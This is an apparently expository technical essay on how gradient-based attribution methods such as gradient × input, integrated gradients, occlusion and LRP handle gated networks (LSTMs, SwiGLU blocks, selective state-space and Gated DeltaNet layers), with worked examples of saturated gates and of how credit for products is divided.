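# Gradient-Based Explanation of Gated Networks and Selective State-Space Models

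## Gated networks and the methods used to explain them

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a series of measurements, into an output by passing numbers through layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Many networks also multiply one computed quantity by another. When the multiplier depends on the input and controls how much of the other quantity passes, it is called a gate, and the quantity it multiplies is called the signal. A gate near zero blocks the signal and a gate near one lets it through, so the same word can strongly affect the output in one sentence and have no effect in another.

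People often explain a network's output by attribution, which gives each input a score for its share in that output. The attribution methods that need the least computation rely on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. Researchers developed most of these methods on networks without gates. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) noted in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* that research on interpretable AI had concentrated on feed-forward networks, especially those for image recognition. Gated networks cause problems for these methods that depend on the details of the networks' equations, so this section presents the equations first.

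### The LSTM

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from the 1990s. It is recurrent: it reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory, its state, from each step to the next. In the notation of Arras and colleagues, with the usual tanh curve filled in, one step looks like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z y_{t-1} + b_z) &&\text{(cell input, the signal)}\\
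i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i y_{t-1} + b_i) &&\text{(input gate)}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f y_{t-1} + b_f) &&\text{(forget gate)}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} &&\text{(state)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o y_{t-1} + b_o) &&\text{(output gate)}\\
y_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) &&\text{(output)}
\end{aligned}
$$

$x_t$ is the input at step $t$, and $y_{t-1}$ is the output of the previous step. Training sets the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$, which then stay the same for every input. The sigmoid $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

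The input gate sets how much of the new signal enters the state, and the forget gate sets how much of the old state remains. The output gate sets how much of the state reaches the rest of the network at each step.

The forget gate matters most for gradients. Along the direct route through the state, the gradient from the last step back to an earlier one is multiplied by $f$ at every step. If $f$ is 1, the gradient does not shrink, and the first word of a text gets as strong a training signal as the last. Arras and colleagues call this uniform credit assignment. If $f$ is 0.9, only about half a percent of the gradient is left after fifty steps.

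### Gated MLPs

Most current language models are built from two alternating kinds of layer. One kind mixes information between tokens, the words or word pieces of the text. The other, a feed-forward block or MLP, processes each token by itself. In a gated MLP the block multiplies two projections of the same token. The common form is SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020:

$$
\text{SwiGLU}(x) = W_3\,\big[\,\text{SiLU}(W_1 x) \odot (W_2 x)\,\big], \qquad \text{SiLU}(a) = a\,\sigma(a).
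$$

The factor $\text{SiLU}(W_1x)$ is the gate and $W_2x$ is the signal, although both come from the same $x$ and the formula does not fix those roles. The gate can take values outside the range 0 to 1. As $a$ decreases from zero, the gate dips to about −0.28 and then flattens out towards zero. For large positive $a$, it is roughly equal to $a$, which *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) calls the open positive tail. A SiLU gate therefore has only one flat end, compared with two for a sigmoid gate, and the block acts like a product of two linear functions when $a$ is large and positive.

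The open end seems to be more of a convention than a need, at least in small models. In the same paper, language models of 9 and 30 million parameters trained about equally well with a gate that falls back to zero on both sides. Some large models also use gates that are flat at the top. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, caps the gate part of SwiGLU at 10 and keeps the linear part between −10 and 10.

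### State updates computed from the input

A state-space layer is a recurrent layer with a simpler update than the LSTM's. In its original form it uses three fixed matrices, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$ and $y_t = C h_t$, where $h_t$ is the state. Starting from an empty state and substituting each step into the next gives

$$
y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} C A^{\,t-i} B\, x_i .
$$

The weight on an earlier input depends only on how long ago it came. The output is a sum with one term per input, so attribution is easy.

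A selective state-space model replaces the fixed matrices with ones that change at every token:

$$
h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .
$$

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) describes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as functions of the input $x_t$. In Mamba, the best-known example, small networks inside the layer compute a step size $\Delta_t$, along with $B_t$ and $C_t$, from the current token. The layer then sets $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where the matrix $A$ is fixed after training (for both steps, see the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, 2026). Because Mamba keeps $A$ negative, a larger step size erases more of the old state. The same learned weights therefore produce different rules for what to keep, write and read for different texts.

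Substituting again gives $C_4 A_4 A_3 B_2\, x_2$ as the part of $y_4$ that comes from the second token. The third token affects this term through $A_3$, even though the term carries none of the third token's content. So the layer is no longer linear in its input, though it is still linear in its state. Mamba then multiplies the result by another gate, which is a SiLU applied to a projection of the same input.

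Several current language models use a relative of this design called Gated DeltaNet. Its state is a matrix $S_t$ that stores associations between keys and values, both of them vectors computed from tokens. The Qwen Team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, writes the update as

$$
S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}.
$$

The layer first shrinks the whole state by the decay $\alpha_t$, then looks up the value now stored under the key $k_t$, compares it with the new value $v_t$, and writes a fraction $\beta_t$ of the difference. Both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current token, so a token can erase a specific earlier association as well as fade the whole state. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that a variant, Kimi Delta Attention, gives each row of the state matrix its own decay,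 whereas Gated DeltaNet has one decay per attention head. The output of a Gated DeltaNet layer passes through one more gate. The original design used a SiLU for this gate, but the Qwen Team replaced it with a sigmoid after finding consistent improvements, so recent models again use a gate that is flat at both ends.

### Gating in current models

Every mechanism above appears in the published layer layouts of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. SwiGLU is the most widespread. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families use it, and *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) treats it as a standard component of large models.

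Recurrent layers have come back into use more recently. The survey covers eleven leading open-weight models as of September 22, 2026, and five of them contain recurrent layers with input-dependent updates. All eleven also have some attention layers, which compute a weighted average of information taken directly from earlier tokens. In three of the five recurrent models, the attention layers are gated too, meaning they multiply that average by a gate computed from the current token.

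Kimi K3, the largest of the eleven, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is built on Kimi Delta Attention (Kimi, 2026). Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* counts 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use gated attention. Its November 2026 successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps the 69 and changes only the type of gated attention in the other 24. The 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 has nearly the same proportions, with 92 layers that repeat a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one gated attention layer, according to Qwen's model card. AliceAI-Foundation-80B and Solar Open 2 also mix their layers three to one, and 36 of Solar Open 2's 48 layers are recurrent. Solar Open 2's developers removed all explicit position information (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026), so only the recurrent state carries word order.

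These designs are usually chosen for efficiency, because a recurrent state stays the same size as the text grows. They may also improve quality. The Qwen Team trained three otherwise similar models of 25 billion parameters. The one with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers averaged 53.8 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 49.9 percent for the one with attention in every layer. The team notes that the comparison does not isolate which component causes the gain. Its Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses more gating than most models. Every attention, recurrent and feed-forward block receives its input through a sigmoid gate, so any gradient that passes through a block also passes through a gate.

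*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models made mostly of Mamba-2 layers and expert layers (sets of feed-forward blocks of which each token uses only a few), with a small number of attention layers. The largest model has 550 billion parameters and 256 heads per Mamba layer, each with a state of 128 by 64 numbers (NVIDIA, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). Each Mamba layer therefore holds about 2.1 million numbers in memory, all subject to rules that change at every token. The smaller *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is an exception because it has a gated memory but no gated MLPs. Its expert layers apply a squared ReLU (zero for negative numbers, the square for positive ones) and have no second projection to multiply the result by.

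### A gated memory in numbers

A memory with a single unit is enough to show how these updates behave. Let each token consist of a value $v$, a write marker $m$ and a reset marker $r$, with both markers either 0 or 1. The signal is $v$ itself, and

$$
i_t = \sigma(8m_t - 4), \qquad f_t = \sigma(4 - 8r_t), \qquad c_t = i_t v_t + f_t c_{t-1}, \qquad c_0 = 0 .
$$

This is an LSTM state without feedback from earlier outputs. It is also a selective state-space model, with $f_t$ as $A_t$, $i_t$ as $B_t$ and $C_t$ equal to 1. A write marker raises the input gate from 0.018 to 0.982, and a reset marker lowers the forget gate from 0.982 to 0.018.

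| Token | $v$ | $m$ | $r$ | Input gate | Forget gate | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.491 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

The memory stores the first value, keeps little of the second, larger value, and loses nearly everything at the third token. If the final state is the output, the output is close to zero because of the third token, even though that token's value is zero and it added nothing to the memory.

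### The attribution methods

Write $F(x)$ for the output to be explained and $x_i$ for one of the input numbers. The gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$ states how sensitive the output is to $x_i$, which is not yet a share of the output. Gradient × input turns it into one:

$$
\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.
$$

For a linear function $F = \sum_i w_i x_i$, gradient times input gives $w_i x_i$, which is exactly what each input contributes. For any other function, it uses the slope at the actual input as if that slope held all the way down to zero.

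Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, drops that assumption. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information and is often all zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

$$
\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .
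$$

In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the formula matches the Aumann–Shapley charge, an older rule for sharing costs.

Occlusion uses no gradient. It sets one input to zero, runs the network again and records the change in output, defined here as the original output minus the new one. This measures the effect of zeroing the input directly rather than estimating it, but it needs one run per input, and the modified inputs can be unlike anything in the training data.

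The three methods give the following scores when applied to the final state of the small memory with an all-zero baseline. All three give a score of zero to inputs that were already zero.

| Input | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 | 0.009 | 0.059 | 0.009 |
| Write marker of token 1 | 0.001 | 0.093 | 0.009 |
| Value of token 2 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
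| Reset marker of token 3 | −0.070 | −0.151 | −0.480 |
| Sum, before rounding | −0.060 | 0.009 | −0.463 |

All three methods rank the reset marker as the strongest influence, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of almost seven. Without the marker, the memory would have ended at 0.489, so occlusion gives −0.480. Gradient × input gives the smallest value because it uses the gradient at a point where the forget gate is almost closed and the sigmoid is nearly flat. Integrated gradients gives a value between the two because its path raises all the inputs together, so the forget gate closes while the memory is only partly filled.

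Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, takes another route. It starts with the output score, which it calls relevance, and passes it backward through the network with a separate rule for each kind of layer. For a linear layer, where unit $s$ receives the sum $\sum_j a_j w_{js}$ from the units $j$ below it, the basic rule hands relevance down in proportion to what each unit contributed:

$$
R_j = \sum_s \frac{a_j w_{js}}{\epsilon_s + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j's}}\,R_s .
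$$

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 4 and receives contributions of 3 and −1, which sum to 2. Its two inputs then get relevances of 6 and −2. The small term $\epsilon_s$ has the same sign as the sum and keeps the division stable when contributions nearly cancel, but it also absorbs some relevance. Biases count as an extra input, and their share of the relevance is not passed further back.

Sarpong and Commey note that this rule gives the same result as gradient × input in bias-free networks made only of linear layers and ReLUs. LRP differs from gradient × input only where the user chooses a different rule. In a gated network, the user has to choose one, because this rule applies to sums and a gate is a product.

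### What a good attribution has to satisfy

The methods often disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Researchers have therefore tried to specify in advance the conditions an attribution must satisfy.

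Completeness requires the scores to sum to the change in output between baseline and input, $\sum_i \phi_i = F(x) - F(x')$, which is 0.009 in the small memory. Integrated gradients satisfies this by construction. The other two columns have negative sums even though the output is positive, so their entries are not shares of the output.

LRP's version of completeness is conservation, which requires the relevance entering each layer on the backward pass to equal the relevance leaving it. If this holds at every layer, the input scores sum to $F(x)$, apart from what the biases and the stabilizing term absorb. Unlike completeness, conservation can be checked layer by layer, so a violation shows where the method fails. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked Mamba this way and found that gradient × input breaks conservation in the SiLU function, the selective state update and the gate on the layer's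 output.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks which compute the same function get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion satisfy this requirement because they depend only on $F$. LRP may violate it because its rules follow the layers, so rewriting a formula without changing its result can change the attributions. How much this should count against LRP is debatable, since the arrangement of the layers is arguably part of what one wants explained, but it also involves arbitrary choices.

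Meeting the requirements does not make an attribution right. Sarpong and Commey give the example $F = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives each factor ½. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives everything to $x_2$. Both attributions are complete, but they explain changes from different baselines. Failing a requirement is good evidence that something went wrong, but meeting one is little evidence that the scores match what the network does. Checking that match takes an experiment.

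Gated networks add three difficulties. First, a saturated gate is on the flat part of its curve and has almost no gradient, even when moving it to the other end would change the output completely. Second, a gate and the signal it multiplies have their effect only together, so no single way of dividing the credit between them is correct. Third, when the state is input-dependent, a token can matter by changing how long the memory keeps other tokens. The reset token did this while contributing no content of its own.

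## What a saturated gate does to gradients and path integrals

The smallest gated network is one sigmoid gate that multiplies one signal:

$$
y = \sigma(g)\,s .
$$

The number $g$ that goes into the sigmoid is the gate's pre-activation, and any credit a method gives to $g$ counts here as credit for the gate. The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))$, so the two partial derivatives are

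$$
\frac{\partial y}{\partial s} = \sigma(g), \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial g} = \sigma(g)\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\,s .
$$

When the gate is wide open, $\sigma(g)$ is close to 1, so the factor $1-\sigma(g)$ brings the derivative with respect to $g$ close to 0, and the gradient doesn't reveal the gate's influence. When the gate is shut, $\sigma(g)$ is close to 0. It is a factor in the derivatives with respect to both $g$ and the signal, so both are close to 0 and the signal's influence is obscured too.

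If $g = 8$ and $s = 1$, the output is 0.9997. Gradient × input assigns 0.9997 to the signal and about 0.003 to the gate, yet moving $g$ to 0 would halve the output, a change almost two hundred times the gate's score. At $g=-8$, the output is 0.0003 and both scores are close to zero, although opening the gate would raise the output to 1.

### Integrated gradients as a remedy

Integrated gradients was originally developed to address saturation. A year before the paper that made the method standard, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled the inputs of several trained networks from zero to full strength in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. The outputs usually stopped changing before the inputs reached full strength. In an image classifier, most of the plotted output curves had flattened by a fifth of full strength.

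They also tested an LSTM that predicted the next word of a newspaper text. They scaled the vectors of the first ten words in 20 passages, and in 19 of them the predicted probability was flat near full strength. In one example, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.531 after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient for "more" was −0.0009, while integrated gradients gave the word 0.661, with a total of 0.532 over all four words. The integrated gradients result looks much more sensible, but they checked the LSTM results only for plausibility. The probability curves also describe the whole network, including the softmax that turns scores into probabilities, so they do not show whether the gates saturated.

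The argument for integrating is easiest to see with one input. Sarpong and Commey use $f(x) = 1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$, where the output is 0.993 higher than at $x=0$. Gradient × input gives 0.034, while integrated gradients recovers the full 0.993. Completeness guarantees this because $x$ is the only input, so its attribution must equal the whole change in output. For a gate and its signal, which are two inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of their attributions.

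### The straight path through one gate

With a zero baseline, the straight path scales both factors together, so at position $\alpha$ the gate's pre-activation is $\alpha g$ and the signal is $\alpha s$. The function $\ln(1+e^u)$ has the sigmoid as its derivative, which gives the signal's attribution in closed form. The gate gets the rest of the output:

$$
\phi_s = s\int_0^1 \sigma(\alpha g)\,d\alpha = s\,\frac{\ln(1+e^{g})-\ln 2}{g}, \qquad \phi_g = \sigma(g)\,s-\phi_s .
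$$

For $s=1$ the values are:

| $g$ | Output | Gradient × input: signal | Gradient × input: gate | Integrated gradients: signal | Integrated gradients: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 | 0.913 | 0.086 |
| 80 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.991 | 0.009 |
| −8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.003 | 0.087 | −0.086 |

At $g=8$ the gate's score is about thirty times what gradient × input gave it, which is an improvement. But raising $g$ from 8 to 80 cuts the score to a tenth while the output barely changes. For large positive $g$, $\ln(1+e^g)$ is practically $g$ and $\sigma(g)$ is practically 1, so

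$$
\phi_g \approx s\,\frac{\ln 2}{g}.
$$

An open gate's share of the attribution therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to its pre-activation, however essential the gate is. This happens because the gate opens before the signal has grown much. At $g=80$, it is already 98 percent open a twentieth of the way along the path. Nearly all the signal's growth comes later, so the signal is given most of the attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues had speculated that scaling works because it sets off, one after another, the events in a network that contribute to the prediction. A sigmoid gate does open along the path, but too early to receive much attribution.

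Numerical integration can make this worse. With 20 evenly spaced points, each at the end of its step, the gate's score at $g=80$ is 0.004 instead of 0.009, because only the first point or two fall where the gate's value is still changing.

The last row of the table shows a different fault. Almost nothing passes the gate at $g=-8$, yet the two factors get scores of +0.087 and −0.086, which add up to the correct total. The path begins with the gate half open, so the output rises to about 0.035 before the closing gate brings it back down. The scores come from this temporary rise, which occurs only between the baseline and the input.

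SiLU gates, which are used in SwiGLU blocks, avoid the first fault because they keep rising at large positive $g$. For $g=8$ and $s=1$, the output is 8.00, and integrated gradients assigns 3.90 to the signal and 4.10 to the gate. They still have the second fault, since at $g=-8$ the output is only −0.003 but the scores are −0.102 for the signal and +0.100 for the gate.

In a real network $g$ is a hidden quantity, which the network computes from its inputs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden units by splitting the integral with the chain rule. They call the result conductance:

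$$
\text{Cond}_h = \sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .
$$

If $g$ and $s$ are both linear in the inputs and have no bias, their conductances are exactly the values in the table. Conductance recovers credit that a local gradient misses. In an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, a unit computes $2x$ and the next layer caps it at 1. (The printed formula takes a maximum, but the numbers only fit a minimum.) At $x=1$, gradient × activation gives the unit 0 and conductance gives it 1. On an image classifier, the advantage was less clear. When they removed filters one at a time, the change in output correlated 0.92 with gradient × activation and 0.79 with conductance. They considered the comparison biased towards the gradient, since removing one filter is much like taking a derivative.

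### A baseline that closes the gate

The trouble at both ends comes partly from the baseline. Zero sounds like the absence of everything, but $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so a zero baseline leaves a sigmoid gate half open. An obvious alternative is to start the path with the gate shut, at $g'=-8$ and $s'=0$. For an input of $g=8$ and $s=1$, the signal's attribution becomes

$$
\phi_s = \frac{\ln(1+e^{8})-\ln(1+e^{-8})}{16} = 0.5,
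$$

and the gate gets the other half. This looks like a reasonable answer, but it owes a good deal to the choice of 8 twice. If the baseline is at $-b$ and both ends are well saturated, the gate's share is about $b/(g+b)$:

| Baseline pre-activation | Input pre-activation | Signal | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.913 | 0.086 |
| −8 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −8 | 80 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| −80 | 8 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
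| −8 | −8 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The gate opens when the path crosses $g=0$, and it is credited with the signal present at that point. Where the crossing falls depends on how far $g$ lies beyond saturation at each end of the path, which is almost impossible to tell from the output at either end. A closed baseline therefore keeps the gate's share from being small by default, but the split is still just as arbitrary.

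The last row no longer has the spurious pair of scores, but it also doesn't show that the gate blocks the signal, because the gate was already shut at the baseline. A baseline with an open gate, $g'=8$, would give the signal +0.5 and the gate −0.5, which does show the blocking. A layer usually has some gates that end up open and others that end up closed, so no single baseline gate value is likely to suit all of them.

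The user cannot normally set the gates directly either. The user chooses a baseline input, and the gate starts at the value its bias gives it. In the small memory of the previous section, zero inputs left the input gate nearly shut and the forget gate nearly open. Attributions also depend on the baseline in models without gates. According to Sarpong and Commey, Sturmfels and colleagues found that switching from a zero baseline to a mean baseline can change the sign of most features' attributions for the same model and input.

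### Repairs that change the path

A path from baseline to input need not be straight. For any smooth path $\gamma$ between the two,

$$
\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha ,
$$

and the scores still sum to the change in output. The total depends only on the end points and the split depends on the route. This gives researchers a lot of freedom, and they have used it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* alone lists paths that deblur an image, follow adversarial examples or stay within what a generative model can produce, in its 2026 overview of the field.

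Four repairs address saturation directly. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) dropped the saturated part of the path by stopping the integral at the first point where the output had covered 90 percent of its total change. They did this because of what they measured on three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The saturated part accounted for only a tenth of the change in output, but its attributions had a norm 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as those from the part before it. Individual pixels still have gradients in the saturated part, and these cancel when summed across pixels but remain in the attribution map as noise.

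The output stops changing in those classifiers, but in the gate example the growing signal keeps the output rising to the end of the path, even after the gate saturates. The cut therefore falls at $\alpha=0.90$ and removes credit almost only from the signal.

Integrated Decision Gradients, by Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replaces the cut with a continuous weight. It multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point of the path:

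$$
\phi_i = (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .
$$

A stretch of the path where the output is flat then contributes nothing. Walker and colleagues state that the method keeps the formal properties of integrated gradients, but its scores sum to the integral of $(dF/d\alpha)^2$, which in general differs from the change in output. For the gate, the weight is close to 1 along most of the path and the result hardly changes.

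*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) bends the path to avoid strong gradients on irrelevant pixels. At each step, it moves only the features with the smallest absolute gradient, in practice the lowest tenth. The attributions still satisfy completeness. While the signal is zero, the output's derivative with respect to the gate is exactly zero, so the gate moves first and reaches 8 without affecting the output. The signal then moves and receives all the credit. (Sarpong and Commey describe the selection rule the other way round, with the steepest feature first, which would have split the credit in half.) Kapishnikov and colleagues also allow anchor points that pull the path back to the straight line, and adding more of them moves the gate's score back towards 0.086.

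The fourth repair builds the path and the baseline together. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) starts at the input, picks a reference example from another class, and repeatedly steps in the direction that most quickly makes the network's internal representation resemble that of the reference. These steps form the path, and the last point is the baseline. For the gate at $g=8$, with the output as the representation and a reference output of zero, the output's slope with respect to the signal is about 3,000 times its slope with respect to the gate, so the path removes the signal and leaves the gate where it was. The method may work better on a closed gate, since both slopes are then equally small and the steps have a normalized length, so the path can still leave the flat region.

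For $g=8$, $s=1$ and, except for IG², a zero baseline, the methods give:

| Method | Signal | Gate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.913 | 0.086 | 1.000 |
| Path cut at 90 percent | 0.814 | 0.086 | 0.900 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.925 | 0.088 | 1.013 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| IG² | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

None of the four restores the gate's credit, and two remove it entirely. They were built to handle misleading gradients, but a saturated gate's gradient is missing.

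Newer variants will probably also give a saturated gate too little credit. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines placed along the straight line and proves that this is equivalent to giving later points on the path more weight. If the baselines are evenly spread, the gate's score at $g=8$ drops from 0.086 to 0.025, because the later points are the saturated ones. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that divide each small change in output among the features according to their gradients at that point. Any such method that gives no share to a feature with zero gradient will give no credit to a gate once changing it no longer affects the output.

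### Evidence from images and from recurrent networks

The four repairs were developed on image classifiers, and their published successes are now mostly of historical interest. Miglani and colleagues compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels. A larger area between the two output curves means a better ranking, and on the Inception-v3 classifier that area was 0.284 with the shortened path and 0.249 with the full one. Walker and colleagues reported that their method beat the shortened path and Guided Integrated Gradients on ImageNet.

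Zhuo and Ge tested more widely, on photographs, faces, maps of defects on silicon wafers, a small synthetic task and a convolutional network that sorts questions by type. IG² beat plain integrated gradients on most measures. Guided Integrated Gradients did not always, and on faces it located the relevant regions less well (0.653 against 0.705, where 1 is perfect). The wafer experiment also separates the effects of the path and the baseline. Integrated gradients with a black baseline scored 0.732 on the same measure. Changing only the baseline raised this to 0.845, and adding the new path raised it to 0.849. The new path helped more on some other measures.

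Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, apply the idea to language models, scoring the connections between a model's components along a path modelled on that of IG². For one connection they examined, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. The sets of connections they selected using the new path reproduced the model's behaviour up to 17.7 percent better than those selected by earlier gradient-based methods. They tested three sizes of GPT-2, whose feed-forward blocks have no gates.

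Literature searches found no test of any of the four on an LSTM, its simpler relative the GRU, or a selective state-space model. The closest work is by Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), who modified integrated gradients for time series in *TIMING* and tested the result mainly on a single-layer GRU. They worried that scaling a whole series at once preserves its internal relations and produces inputs unlike any in the training data. Their method keeps randomly chosen segments at their actual values, scales the rest, and averages over many such choices.

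This approach helps with saturated gates, although it was not designed for them. When the signal stays at full strength while the gate moves from 0 to 8, the gate receives a score of 0.5. If each factor stays fixed in half of the runs in which the other moves, the gate's average score is 0.293 at $g=8$ and still 0.254 at $g=80$, so it no longer shrinks toward zero as $g$ grows. However, the method loses completeness, because at $g=8$ the two scores sum to 1.25 for an output of 1. In a recurrent network, the masks act on the input series, so they help most when the content and the event that controls the gate lie in different segments.

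The results on the GRU are encouraging but uneven. Jang and colleagues removed data points in order of attribution and added up the changes in the prediction after each removal. On hospital records, over the first 50 points, the total was 0.366 for their method and 0.342 for integrated gradients, each with a standard error of 0.021. The totals were 1.578 and 0.752 on boiler sensor data, and 0.409 and 0.405 on the Freezer dataset. Their comparison of 13 methods included none of the four path repairs, so we cannot use it to rank the repairs on gated networks.

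The algebra proves that gradient × input and integrated gradients can give a decisive sigmoid gate an arbitrarily small score, and that changing the baseline or path can shift credit without changing the prediction. It does not show how often this distorts an explanation, which depends partly on how many gates in a trained network are saturated and on which tokens control them. If one token determines both the gate and the signal, its total under integrated gradients is correct however the credit is divided inside the unit. The explanation is distorted when one token supplies the content and another controls the gate, and only experiments on networks can measure how large the distortion is in that case.

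## How credit for a product is divided

Gradient × input can misstate an input's effect on a product even when no gate is saturated. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two factors that depend on the same input. Let the input be $X=3$ and the factors $4X=12$ and $5X=15$. Their product is 180, so setting $X$ to zero changes it by 180. But the product equals $20X^2$, whose derivative at $X=3$ is 120, so gradient × input gives $3 \times 120 = 360$.

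The doubling comes from the product rule. The derivative has one term for changing the first factor while the second stays fixed, and another for the reverse. Multiplying each term by $X$ gives 180, which is the whole product. Edin and colleagues correct this by halving the gradient wherever a language model multiplies two computed quantities. That happens twice in attention and once in a gated MLP.

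Factors that come from different inputs cause the same problem. For $F=x_1x_2$, gradient × input assigns the whole product to both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Occlusion does too, because setting either input to zero makes the product zero. Each score correctly measures how the output would change without that input, but the two scores can't both be shares of one output.

### Why the error grows with depth

A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if scaling all its inputs by $\alpha$ scales its output by $\alpha^k$. Euler's theorem follows from differentiating $F(\alpha x)=\alpha^kF(x)$ with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha=1$:

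$$
\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = k\,F(x).
$$

If a function is homogeneous of degree $k$, its gradient × input scores add up to $k$ times its output. A linear function without a bias has degree 1, and a product of two such functions has degree 2. If every layer multiplies two such linear functions of the layer below, the degree doubles with each layer and reaches $2^L$ after $L$ layers. With ten such layers, the scores add up to 1,024 times the output.

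Real language models combine products with addition. Each block adds its output to its input, so some of the signal skips the block. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that attribution doubles every time a path passes through a gated MLP, once the model's other nonlinear parts are frozen. Scores for paths with different numbers of gates are therefore inflated by different amounts. This can reverse their ranking, which uniform doubling would preserve. For example, if $F=10x_1+x_2^2$ with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, the two terms contribute 10 and 9, but gradient × input gives 10 and 18.

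The squared ReLU in Nemotron 3 Nano's expert layers has no explicit gate but also has degree 2, so gradient × input doubles there too. Normalization layers produce the opposite error. They divide a vector by a measure of its own size, so scaling the vector hardly changes the result. The degree is therefore close to 0, and the scores nearly cancel. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), a version of LRP for attention-based models, adopts an earlier fix that treats the divisor as a constant, so the layer has degree 1 and conserves relevance.

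### What integrated gradients does with exponents

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline removes the overcount. The gradient of a function of degree $k$ has degree $k-1$, so at position $\alpha$ on the path it is $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at the input. The average of $\alpha^{k-1}$ between 0 and 1 is $1/k$, which gives

$$
\phi_i = \frac{1}{k}\,x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.
$$

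In the example with $X=3$, this turns 360 into 180. If a function is a sum of parts with different degrees, integrated gradients divides each part by its degree, so the two terms of $10x_1+x_2^2$ get the correct attributions of 10 and 9.

The total is now right, but integrated gradients divides credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, which users may not expect. For $F=x_1^2x_2$, gradient × input gives $2F$ to $x_1$ and $F$ to $x_2$. Dividing by the degree, 3, gives them shares of 2/3 and 1/3.

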